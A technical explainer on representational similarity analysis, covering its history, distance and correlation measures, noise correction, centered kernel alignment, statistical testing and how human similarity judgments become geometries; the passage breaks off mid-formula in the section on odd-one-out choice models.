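# Representational similarity analysis and its limits: why a model can match human choices without matching human representational geometry

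## What representational geometry is and why it is compared across minds and machines

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems organise the same set of items. The systems can be very different, such as a region of a human brain and a layer of an artificial neural network, or a person's brain and a monkey's. Neuroscientists introduced the method under that name in 2008, building on older work in psychology and philosophy, and researchers now also apply it to language models and image models. An RSA comparison usually produces a single number. Because that number leaves out some information about the two systems, a high one does not by itself prove that a model represents the world as people do.

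### The correspondence problem

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which outputs a number when the network processes an input. Given a photograph of a cat, one layer might produce a list of a thousand numbers, which is that layer's *representation* of the photograph. Similarly, a brain region's representation is the pattern of activity that the photograph evokes across its neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) gives a coarser version of this pattern because it tracks blood oxygen instead of recording from cells directly. It produces one number for each voxel, a small block of tissue often about two millimetres on a side.

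We can't tell whether the network and the brain region represent the cat alike by comparing the two lists entry by entry, because nothing determines which unit goes with which neuron. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, points out that a one-to-one pairing may not exist and would be hard to find if it did. The same problem arises between two brains of the same species. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, note that different individuals have different numbers of neurons, so no complete neuron-to-neuron matching is possible. They compare the situation to fingerprints, whose fine pattern is unique to each individual even though fingers do the same job in everyone.

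One solution is to estimate a mapping from one set of units to the other, but this can be difficult and generally requires separate experimental data. RSA does not require a mapping.

### Comparing distances

Take three items: a cat, a dog and a lorry. A toy layer of three units responds to the cat with the numbers (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), to the dog with (0.8, 0.9, 0.2) and to the lorry with (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe such lists as points in a space with one axis per unit (or per neuron), and points have distances between them. Here the cat and the dog lie close together and the lorry lies far from both. The *representational geometry* of the layer is the full set of these distances, one for every pair of items. Written out as a table with one row and one column per item, it becomes a *representational dissimilarity matrix*, or RDM:

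| | cat | dog | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| dog | 0.17 | 0 | 1.21 |
| lorry | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0 |

The numbers in this table are straight-line distances. Other measures could be used, and the choice matters. The table is symmetric and has zeros down the diagonal, so three items yield only three distinct distances.

A brain region with hundreds of voxels yields a table of the same shape, because the rows and columns stand for items, not units. If the region's distances were 0.2 for cat and dog, 0.7 for dog and lorry, and 0.9 for cat and lorry, we could compare the two tables without knowing what any voxel does. The only firm requirement is that both systems receive the same stimuli, as *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) notes.

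The last step is to correlate the corresponding cells of the two tables. The result is called the RDM correlation, or RSA score. A Pearson correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the two sets of distances follow a rising or falling straight line when plotted against each other. A rank correlation (usually Spearman's) first replaces each distance with its rank, from smallest to largest, so that only the order matters. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes two representations as similar under a rank correlation "when they rank pairs of points in the same order". The toy layer and the imaginary brain region would have a rank correlation of 1, although their distances differ in size and their units are unrelated.

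### From psychology to neuroscience

The idea is much older than representational similarity analysis. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how similar the shapes of American states are, sometimes from outline drawings and sometimes from the states' names alone. Tversky (1979) reports that the two sets of judgments closely resembled each other. So whatever people have in mind when they think of a state's shape, it preserves how that shape relates to the others.

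Shepard and Chipman concluded that a mental representation of a square only has to be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light; it does not have to be square itself. They called this a *second-order isomorphism*, a correspondence between relations among things and relations among their representations. A first-order isomorphism would be a resemblance between each thing and its own representation. *Renewing the respect for similarity* objects that such a resemblance only postpones the problem, since something would still have to make sense of the inner replica. The 1970 design is still in use. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, people judged the similarity of photographs of natural scenes, or of sentences describing them. The judgments of sentences closely matched those of images, and they predicted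 the brain responses of a separate group of people who viewed the scenes.

Shimon Edelman applied the idea to vision, arguing in 1998 that the visual system needs to represent the similarity between shapes rather than the geometry of each shape by itself. The same year, he and his colleagues applied similarity analysis to fMRI patterns, work that Kriegeskorte and colleagues credit as pioneering. According to the review *Examining Similarity Structure*, the arrangement of object categories in people's visual cortex closely matched the arrangement implied by their similarity judgments.

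Meanwhile, philosophers had been arguing over whether such comparisons make sense. Paul Churchland had proposed that the meaning of a concept is its position in the space of a network's (or a brain's) possible activity patterns. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that this lets us compare two people's concepts only if both people share the same space. They would then have to share its dimensions, and to decide whether their dimensions are the same, we would already need to know when two meanings are the same, which was the original problem.

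Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that two spaces can be compared without matching their dimensions, by checking whether the points in each stand at the same distances from one another. Later papers usually cite the fuller version published in 2000. Their procedure, already recognisable as RSA, computes the distance between every pair of activity patterns in each network, then correlates the two lists of distances. Shifting, rotating or mirroring either space doesn't affect the result because the distances stay the same, and the correlation removes differences of overall scale.

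Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave different groups of networks the same light measurements in different codes, which they likened to species having different sense organs. Networks with the same input code but different random starting weights developed geometries that correlated above 0.87. Among three of the four codes, the geometries of networks with different codes still correlated above 0.8. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten internal units had geometries that correlated at about 0.93 on average when they shared an input code.

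The agreement across those three codes is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because the codes were similar to begin with; two had almost identical geometries before any learning. The fourth code was a better test because it numbered the samples in the order of the data file, which made its geometry almost unrelated to the others. Networks trained on it agreed less well with the rest, and in the second experiment the correlation fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought the most likely reason was shorter training. They may have been right, but the result is also an early example of networks that had learned to name the same colours with quite different internal geometries.

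Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that even identical geometries can mean different things, as Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues recount in the supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*. Suppose the dimensions of one person's space are size and speed, and a dog sits at "small" and "medium". The dimensions of another person's space are usefulness and furriness, and the dog again sits at "small" and "medium". The positions match, but the two people represent dogs differently. Laakso and Cottrell's method does not rule this out, and RSA has the same limitation.

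Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) gave the method its name and standard form in *Representational similarity analysis*. They wanted to connect three bodies of work in neuroscience, on brain measurement, behaviour and computational models, which lacked a common way to compare results. RDMs provide one because they can be computed from any of the three. The paper demonstrated the approach by relating fMRI patterns from two human visual areas to a range of computational models.

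### Humans and monkeys looking at the same pictures

A companion study from the same year, in which Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared humans and monkeys, did the most to show what the method could do. It examined the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that processes whole objects. Two monkeys and four people saw the same 92 photographs of isolated objects, including faces, body parts, animals, fruit and tools. Electrodes recorded from 674 single cells in the monkeys, one at a time, while an fMRI scanner measured several hundred voxels in the people. Directly comparing a spike rate in a macaque neuron with blood oxygen in a block of human tissue would not have meant much.

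The 92 pictures give 4,186 pairs, and across those pairs the monkey and human distances correlated at 0.49. When the researchers shuffled the picture labels 10,000 times, they hardly ever got a match as good. In both species the patterns fell into two large clusters, animate and inanimate, with faces and bodies forming smaller clusters among the animate things, even though the analysis used no category labels. The species agreed least on an aubergine and the back of a human head, the only two pictures that the human participants had called ambiguous.

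A shared split between animate and inanimate things could by itself produce a sizeable correlation, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues also measured the correlation within categories. It was 0.66 among pictures of humans and 0.51 among all animate things, but only 0.20 among inanimate things. Within human faces they found no match (−0.05, on just 66 pairs). One explanation they offer is that each species represents the faces of its own kind in a special way. The overall correlation of 0.49 therefore averages over categories with very different levels of agreement, from strong to none.

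In the same study, the geometry of human IT correlated at 0.38 with that of human early visual cortex, an area near the start of visual processing that showed little trace of the animate–inanimate division. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 0.49, because it comes from a single set of scans while the 0.49 spans two kinds of measurement. Still, the geometries of two regions can evidently correlate moderately even when one largely lacks the other's most prominent structure.

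The review *Representational maps in the brain* calls the study influential because it applied the same analysis across two species and two types of data, and *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) uses it as an exemplary case. The team also took a smaller step that was important for work on artificial networks. They computed RDMs for a set of simple vision models and found that none of them produced the category clusters. Researchers could now test a model against a brain by comparing their geometries, and Kriegeskorte suspected that only a model trained on categories or on meaning would pass.

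### What "human-like representation" can mean

A claim that a model has human-like representations may be about its choices. For example, a person and a model might both pick the lorry when asked which of the cat, the dog and the lorry is the odd one out. A model's *behavioural alignment* is the degree to which its choices agree with human ones over many such trials.

The claim may instead concern *geometric alignment*, which is how well the model's internal RDM agrees with a human one. This requires more than matching human choices. If the cat–dog distance in the table above rose from 0.17 to 1.1, the lorry would still be the odd one out, even though the cat would be nearly as far from the dog as from the lorry. There is also more than one human geometry to match. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe related but distinct RDMs from human IT and from human similarity judgments. Both separate animate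 from inanimate things and faces from bodies, but the judgments also separate human from nonhuman and man-made from natural.

The strongest version of the claim is that the model detects the same features of the world as people do and processes them in the same way. RSA was not designed to establish this. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) notes that such comparisons concern how structures compare across systems, not primarily what evidence shows that a system represents a given feature. Dujmović and colleagues go further, arguing that mistaken inferences from geometry to mechanism could explain some of the contradictory findings about how closely deep networks resemble primate vision.

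Two systems that extracted the same features by the same computation would have the same geometry and make the same choices. Researchers mostly have to reason the other way, from choices to geometry and from geometry to computation, because choices are easy to collect, geometries are harder to measure, and the computation inside a brain or a large network is the hardest to observe. This reverse inference is less safe. Two systems may also differ in their *readout*, the computation that turns an internal representation into an answer. Researchers therefore need to establish whether a model that chooses as people do is likely to have a similar geometry, and whether a model with a similar geometry is likely to work as people do.

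## How activations become a matrix of distances, and two matrices one score

An RSA comparison has five steps: choose the items, record the activity that each one evokes, compute the distance between every pair, correlate the two RDMs, and test the result. Researchers can reasonably make different decisions at each step, and those decisions affect the final score more than one might expect.

### Items and activity patterns

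A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 items give 190 distances. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, distinguish sets that cover everything of interest from sets that only sample it. A study of finger movements can include all five fingers, but a study of vision can include only a few of the pictures a person might see. The vision study's conclusions hold only for those pictures unless the statistics account for the sampling.

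To record activity from an artificial network, researchers show it each item and read off the outputs of one layer. Most trained networks give the same outputs each time they see an item, but brain responses vary. With electrodes, researchers count each neuron's spikes in a short window after the picture appears. Neurons that fire more also vary more from trial to trial. As one fix, van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* taking the square root of the counts before further analysis. With fMRI, the blood response to one picture overlaps with the response to the next, so researchers fit a regression that estimates how strongly each voxel responded to each picture. They usually fit it separately for each run (one continuous stretch of scanning), which gives several independent estimates of every pattern.

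The measuring instrument can also change the geometry. Schütt and colleagues simulated voxels that averaged over neighbouring units in one layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, then tried to identify the layer from the simulated data. When their analyses ignored the averaging, they systematically picked the wrong layer. A poor match between a model and an fMRI scan may therefore result from how voxels average activity rather than from a fault in the model.

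### Measuring the distance between two patterns

Write x and y for the patterns that two items evoke. The straight-line distance in the table for the cat, the dog and the lorry is called the Euclidean distance:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}$$

This measure depends only on the difference between the two patterns, wherever they lie in the space, so it is affected by how strong the responses are. The toy layer from earlier responds to a cat with (0.9, 0.8, 0.1). If it responds to a faint picture of the same cat with (0.09, 0.08, 0.01), the two patterns are 1.09 apart, nearly as far as the cat is from the lorry. Many researchers leave out the square root, because squared distances along perpendicular directions add up.

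Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the two patterns, as seen from the point where every unit outputs zero:

$$d(x,y)=1-\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here x · y is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Cosine distance ignores the overall strength of each pattern, so the distance between the faint cat and the full cat is zero.

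Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two patterns across units. It equals the cosine distance after subtracting each pattern's own average, so it ignores the average level of activity as well as the strength. This can help in fMRI, because each voxel pools many neurons, which exaggerates the part of the response that all neurons share. But van den Bosch and colleagues point out that if two items evoke no response at all, only noise remains, and the noise patterns correlate at about zero. The distance is then about 1, which makes the items look far apart even though nobody could tell them apart from the recordings.

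The cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, or "crossnobis" for short, takes account of noise directly:

$$d(x,y)=(x^{(1)}-y^{(1)})^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x^{(2)}-y^{(2)})$$

The superscripts mark two independent measurements, such as two scanner runs (with more runs, one averages over all pairs of different runs). Σ is a table of how much the noise in each channel varies and how much it varies with the noise in every other channel. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks differences along noisy directions. The resulting distance does not depend on the raw scale of the channels, and it tracks how well a simple linear decoder could tell the two items apart. A layer that always gives the same output for the same input has no noise from which to estimate Σ. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix turns the formula into a cross-validated squared Euclidean distance.

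### Two geometries, several scores

Take four items, a, b, c and d, in two systems with three units each, and let h be the square root of 20.75.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry A | (0.5, 0, 0) | (−0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 2, h) | (0, −2, h) |
| Geometry B | (2, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, h) | (0, −0.5, h) |

In geometry A the Euclidean distance from a to c is √(0.25 + 4 + 20.75) = 5, and the other distances follow in the same way:

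| | ab | cd | ac | ad | bc | bd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Geometry B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each geometry consists of two pairs, and both lead to the same odd-one-out choices. They differ in which pair is the tight one.

To compute the Pearson correlation, we first subtract each list's mean, which is 4.17 for both. Geometry A becomes (−3.17, −0.17, 0.83, 0.83, 0.83, 0.83), and geometry B is the same with the first two entries swapped. The products of corresponding entries add up to 3.83, and the squared entries of either list add up to 12.83, so the correlation is 3.83/12.83, or about 0.30.

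The Spearman correlation uses the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves. The four 5s share ranks 3 to 6, so each gets the average, 4.5, and the lists become (1, 2, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5) and (2, 1, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5). The same arithmetic gives 11.5/12.5, which is 0.92.

The gap arises because 4 is nearly as large as 5, so each list of raw distances has just one short distance, and it belongs to a different pair in each list. Ranking shrinks the step from 1 to 4 to one place and widens the step from 4 to 5 to two and a half. Each list of ranks therefore has two low entries and four high ones, and the low entries belong to the same two pairs in both lists.

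Other defensible choices give different scores. Squaring the distances does not change their ranks but raises the Pearson correlation from 0.30 to 0.53. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance gives RDMs with a Pearson correlation of 0.99. Points a and b lie on opposite sides of the origin, so their cosine distance is 2, the largest possible, even though they are the closest pair in geometry A by Euclidean distance. The cosine distance between c and d is 0.32 in A and 0.02 in B, and the other four distances are 1 in both.

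Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, prefer to compare the two matrices with a rank correlation, because a scanner may stretch large and small distances unequally and we can hardly expect a model to predict that. Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend a rank correlation when a model predicts only the order of the distances, and a measure that uses their sizes when the model predicts those too.

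Spearman's correlation also has a weakness: it favours models with many tied distances. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, two crude models that only sorted the items into categories significantly outscored the model that had generated the data. Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub>, a rank correlation that does not reward ties, ranked the true model first. A faster alternative to compute is ρ<sub>a</sub>, the average Spearman correlation when ties are broken at random. It is 0.66 for geometries A and B, which is low partly because of how ρ<sub>a</sub> treats ties. Even comparing geometry A with itself gives only 0.71.

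The choice of correlation can matter less in real data than in the extreme case of four items with two informative distances. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), which compared many brain areas, switching from Pearson to Spearman barely changed the pattern of high and low scores across areas (the two sets of results correlated at 0.99). This is good evidence that the choice had little effect on which areas scored highest, but weaker evidence that it had little effect on the size of any one score.

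### Rotating, shifting and stretching

Laakso and Cottrell point out that rotating, mirroring, shifting or uniformly enlarging a space does not change the score. This holds for Euclidean distances, but not for every measure. Shifting the space changes cosine distances because it moves the points relative to the origin, and even rotating it can change correlation distances because it changes the average activity of each pattern.

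Stretching some directions more than others can lower the RDM correlation. Multiplying the first coordinate of geometry A by 4 and dividing the second by 4 gives geometry B. This change is reversible, so no information is lost, and any readout that takes a weighted sum of the units could work equally well on either geometry, given suitable weights. But the correlation between their RDMs is only 0.30.

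It is debatable whether RSA should react so strongly to a stretch. One argument that it should is that, if noise is equally large in all directions, the distance between two items determines how reliably later processing can tell them apart. Items a and b are then much easier to confuse in geometry A than in geometry B. The argument is weaker for an artificial network without noise, because a later layer can undo the stretch without loss.

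### Noise, shared items and the diagonal

Noise makes distances too large. If two pictures evoke exactly the same pattern, the true distance between them is zero, but two noisy measurements will still differ, so the measured distance will be positive. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, show that the expected squared distance exceeds the true one by the noise variance of the difference divided by the number of measurements averaged.

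Adding the same surplus to every distance changes neither a Pearson nor a rank correlation, but a surplus that varies between pairs can distort both. Pictures with fewer usable trials seem further from everything else, and pictures shown close together in time seem closer to each other because their noise is similar. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated pure noise for four items, with a slight correlation (0.15) between the noise of neighbouring items, and compared two models unrelated to the data. In about 77% of cases, the ordinary RDM correlation was higher for the model that grouped neighbours together.

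Cross-validation removes this bias. An ordinary squared distance multiplies a noisy difference by itself, so the noise gets squared and can't cancel. The cross-validated version multiplies the difference from one run by the difference from another. Because the noise in the two runs is independent, its contribution averages to zero. In the same simulation, cross-validation eliminated the preference for the wrong model, and each model won half the time.

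Cross-validation makes the estimated distances less stable, especially with few runs. With only two runs, the variance doubles when the true distance is zero, and the ordinary method picked the right model more often when the noise was independent across items. Cross-validated distances can also be negative. Van den Bosch and colleagues advise keeping the negative values, because replacing them with zeros would bring the bias back. According to *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026), cross-validation cannot remove the noise bias from correlation distance in the same way. If the noise is uneven and nobody repeated the measurements, no calculation can recover even the order of the distances, so van den Bosch and colleagues recommend a different experiment.

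The cells of an RDM are also not independent. The distances ab and ac both rely on the same measurement of a, so an error in that measurement affects both. If all measurements are equally noisy, half the noise variance in both a − b and a − c comes from a, so the noise in the two differences correlates at 0.5. After squaring, the distances correlate at 0.25. Diedrichsen and colleagues report that methods that ignore these dependencies chose the correct model 3–12% less often than the best available statistical test. The dependencies matter more as the number of items grows, because errors that raise or lower all the distances together become relatively larger.

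Their remedy is to "whiten" the RDMs, which means giving less weight to combinations of cells whose errors tend to move together. With d₁ and d₂ for the two lists of distances and V for the table of covariances between their errors, the whitened score is

$$\frac{d_1^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}d_2}{\sqrt{(d_1^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}d_1)(d_2^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}d_2)}}$$

This is a whitened cosine similarity. Subtracting the mean from each list first turns it into a whitened Pearson correlation. The cosine version suits cross-validated distances, which have a meaningful zero. Most models score close to 1 on it, so Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest comparing each with a dummy model in which all the items are equally far apart. Whitening usually helps, but in recordings from mouse visual cortex, Schütt and colleagues found a few areas that were easier to identify without it.

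Leaving out the diagonal of the RDM avoids inflating the correlation between two systems. Every item is at distance zero from itself in every system, so the diagonal cells match even when the systems differ. For geometries A and B, adding the four diagonal zeros to the six distances raises the Pearson correlation from 0.30 to 0.83.

### Centered kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead of RSA. It starts from similarities and not distances. For each system, compute x · y for every pair of items, including each item with itself, and put the results in a table. Call the two tables K and L. Then centre each table, so that every row and column adds up to zero, and take the cosine similarity between them:

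$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

H is the centring matrix, and tr (the trace) adds up the products of corresponding cells. This is the linear version, which nearly everyone uses. Rotating or uniformly scaling either system's activations doesn't change the score, but stretching them in only some directions does.

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that the difference between RSA and CKA is mostly superficial. Centring RDMs of squared Euclidean distances as CKA centres its kernel matrices, then comparing them by cosine similarity, gives exactly the linear CKA. Without the centring, scores are too high. Two arrangements of three points in a plane can have a CKA of zero, the lowest possible, while their uncentred RDMs still have a cosine similarity of about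 1/3. Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that CKA also equals the whitened cosine similarity of non-cross-validated distances when the noise is equal and independent across items. The equivalence between RSA and CKA does not extend to rank correlations.

The CKA between geometries A and B is 0.89. It is high because CKA weights large features heavily, and the largest feature of both geometries is the gap of length h between the pair ab and the pair cd. The geometries differ in which pair is tighter, but this barely lowers the score.

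CKA is seriously biased upward when there are few items and many units. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) approximate the score for two unrelated random systems. If both systems have P units and the comparison uses N items, the approximation simplifies to P/(P + N + 1). With 92 items, this gives 0.91 for systems with 1,000 units each and 0.99 for systems with 10,000.

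Random patterns in a space with very many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so each item resembles only itself. Both similarity matrices then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and they match for that reason alone. Debiased centered kernel alignment (CKA) corrects for this. Murphy and colleagues used both ordinary and debiased CKA to compare brain recordings of people looking at photographs of objects with two image-recognition networks. Shuffling the brain data, so that each photograph was paired with the response to another, hardly changed the ordinary CKA score, but the debiased score fell to zero. On correctly matched data, debiased CKA gave a small positive score for fMRI but no positive score for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head.

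By contrast, *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) finds that CKA underestimates the similarity of two systems when researchers record only a small sample of their neurons. A raw CKA value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many items and units were used to compute it.

### Picking the best layer

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a network should resemble a given brain area or a layer of another network, so researchers usually compare every layer and report the highest score. But the maximum of many noisy scores is higher than a typical one even when there is no real similarity, and deeper networks have more layers to compare. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that the expected maximum exceeds the average chance score by at most an amount proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs.

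The paper proposes correcting for this by testing the search itself against chance. The test shuffles the items in one system, using the same shuffle for all its layers, then recomputes the score for every layer pair and keeps the maximum. It repeats this a few hundred times and sets the threshold τ at the value that only 5% of the shuffled maxima exceed. If the real maximum T is above τ, the calibrated score is (T − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero.

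This calibration weakened some of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the prominent claim that the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks grow. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of local agreement, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two networks have in common.

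The correction is disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies it to all its measures, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that calibrating a maximum can reverse a trend with model size. The layer pair with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold, and chance scores grow with network size, so the correction may subtract too much from the largest networks. The disappearance of the CKA trend could be partly an artefact of this. The objection makes calibrated scores less trustworthy for ranking networks of different sizes, but the shuffles can still be used to check whether a best-layer score is above chance.

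Researchers can also avoid the problem by splitting the data, though this leaves less data for each step. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe choosing the best of several candidate RDMs on one part of the data and scoring it on the rest. For layers, this means picking the layer with one set of items and reporting its score on another.

### Chance and generalisation

The standard test of whether two RDMs are related is a permutation test that shuffles the item labels, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues used to compare humans with monkeys. Each shuffle reorders the rows and columns of one RDM in the same way, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a score at least as high as the true labels do. Shuffling whole items rather than single cells preserves the dependence between cells.

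Geometries A and B show why this test needs more than a few items. Four items have only 24 possible orders. Four of these, including the true one, give a Pearson correlation of 0.30, another four give 1, and the remaining sixteen give −0.32. Eight of the 24 orders therefore match or exceed the true correlation, so the p-value is 8/24, or 0.33. Even comparing geometry A with itself could not give a p-value below 4/24, or 0.17. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven items, but their software requires 20.

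With enough participants, one can instead compute a score for each person and test whether the scores are reliably above zero. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* does this by randomly flipping the signs of the scores 10,000 times and checking how often the flipped scores give a result as high as the real one.

Passing either test is only weak evidence for a particular model. Physically very similar pictures tend to be close together in any system, so even very different representations usually have positively correlated RDMs. Schütt and colleagues warn against reading a significant score as support for a model, and recommend comparing the model with others. A label permutation test is unsuitable for that comparison because it simulates unrelated RDMs, whereas the relevant null hypothesis is that two models are related to the brain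 equally well.

To compare models, we need to estimate how much their scores would vary if we repeated the experiment. The bootstrap does this by repeatedly sampling the study's people and pictures with replacement and recomputing the scores. Some pictures appear twice in a sample, and the distance between the two copies is zero in every system. These zeros cause the same problem as the zeros on the diagonal, so Schütt and colleagues exclude those cells.

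A comparison of two models should resample the items as well as the people. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that did equally well on a pool of 1,000 items, and tested them on small samples from the pool. When the tests allowed only for variation between people, they gave a significant difference between the models far too often. The false positive rate should have been 5%, but it rose with the number of participants and reached 60% with 40. One model will do slightly better on any particular sample of items by chance, and adding participants measures that advantage more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

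Resampling people and items together overshoots in the other direction, because it counts the measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining three bootstraps, one over people, one over items and one over both:

$$\hat\sigma^2=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{people}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{items}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

Each single bootstrap includes the noise once and the joint bootstrap includes it three times, so the formula counts it once (2 × 2 − 3 = 1). In simulations, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 items.

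### The noise ceiling

A model whose RDM correlates at only 0.35 with the RDMs of the people in a study can still be a good match, because people differ from one another and the measurements are noisy. Even a perfect model of what those people have in common would score below 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of how well such a model would score.

Nobody knows the true shared RDM, so Nili and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds for the ceiling. For the upper bound, they standardise or rank the distances, depending on the chosen correlation, then average everybody's RDMs and correlate the average with each person's own. No single RDM can have a higher average correlation with the group. This bound overestimates the ceiling because the average includes each person's noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's RDM with the average of everyone else's. This underestimates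 the ceiling because the average of a limited group is a noisy estimate of the true RDM.

A model that scores 0.35 has captured nearly everything the data can reveal if the ceiling runs from 0.36 to 0.42, but it is missing most of the structure that people share if the ceiling runs from 0.80 to 0.85. A model can also reach the ceiling because the ceiling is low. Nili and colleagues advise collecting better data in that case, since the existing measurements are too noisy to reveal any remaining errors in the model.

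## How human similarity choices are turned into a geometry

Researchers compute a network's RDM from its activations and a brain region's RDM from recordings. But when they compare a model with human perception, the human RDM usually comes from behaviour. People judge which items are alike, and researchers infer a set of distances from those judgments. These distances depend on the task and on assumptions about how similarity leads to a choice.

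### Ratings, arrangements and choices

The most direct method is to have people rate on a scale how different two items are, one pair at a time, until every pair has been rated. Each rating fills one cell of the RDM. This takes many ratings. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, count 45 for 10 items, 1,225 for 50 and 4,950 for 100. Even 30 items can take 25 to 30 minutes, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Telling apart Santas, stockings, and sneaky Waldos*. People can't see their earlier ratings, so their use of the scale may drift over a long session. But the ratings don't have to be consistent with one another, so they can reveal patterns of similarity that no set of points in a space could reproduce.

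Arranging pictures on a screen is faster than judging them a few at a time, because each move changes one picture's distance to all the others. People drag the pictures around until similar ones are close together and dissimilar ones are far apart. But a screen has only two dimensions, so it can't show four items that all differ equally from one another. Four points can be equally far apart only at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions.

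Kriegeskorte and Mur's solution is to have people arrange the whole set once and then a series of subsets. An algorithm picks the subsets to include the pairs with the weakest evidence so far. These are often items placed close together, where a small slip of the mouse matters most. People spread each subset over the full screen, so the software rescales the arrangements before averaging them. In a test with 12 shapes and four people, the RDMs from two sessions a few days apart correlated at 0.93, and they correlated at 0.85 to 0.89 with RDMs from two methods in which people judge every pair separately. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur, Meys and colleagues, 2013) used the method on a larger set, collecting all 4,560 distances among 96 pictures from each participant in an hour.

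In the odd-one-out task, people see three items and pick the one that fits least with the other two. They don't have to interpret a scale or arrange the items, so the task suits quick online studies. But each trial yields only one of three possible answers, and the number of triplets grows with the cube of the number of items. Large sets therefore need many participants and a statistical model to estimate the choices for untested triplets.

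The three methods may measure different things. *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight similarity tasks, with 100 online participants for each. For photographs of natural objects, tasks based on response times mainly captured visual features, sorting tasks mainly captured meaning, and choice tasks captured both. The tasks differed less when the stimuli were more abstract, which may be why Kriegeskorte and Mur's methods agreed so well on 12 shapes.

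The geometry also depends on the instructions participants receive. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, three groups did the odd-one-out task with the same 190 objects. One group judged the objects by how they look, another by what they are for, and the third by where one would expect to find them. The researchers built a separate model of similarity from each group's choices. Most studies leave the criterion open, so each participant decides what "similar" means.

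### The THINGS choices and the softmax rule

The largest odd-one-out data set for objects uses the THINGS database, which contains photographs of 1,854 kinds of nameable object. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people. The objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the choices cover less than 0.5% of them.

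Researchers infer similarity from a choice by assuming that people keep the most similar pair together and pick the remaining item. Under this assumption, someone who picks the lorry from a cat, a dog and a lorry judges the cat and the dog to be more alike than either is to the lorry. The choice doesn't show whether the lorry is closer to the cat or to the dog.

People also disagree. Two people who judge the same triplet make the same choice only about two-thirds of the time, as Avitan and Golan (2025) note in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. Models of the task therefore give a probability for each choice. The usual formula is a softmax, which turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

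$$p(a\text{ is odd})=\frac{\exp(S_{bc}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T)+\exp(S_{ac}/T)+\exp(S_{bc}/T)}$$

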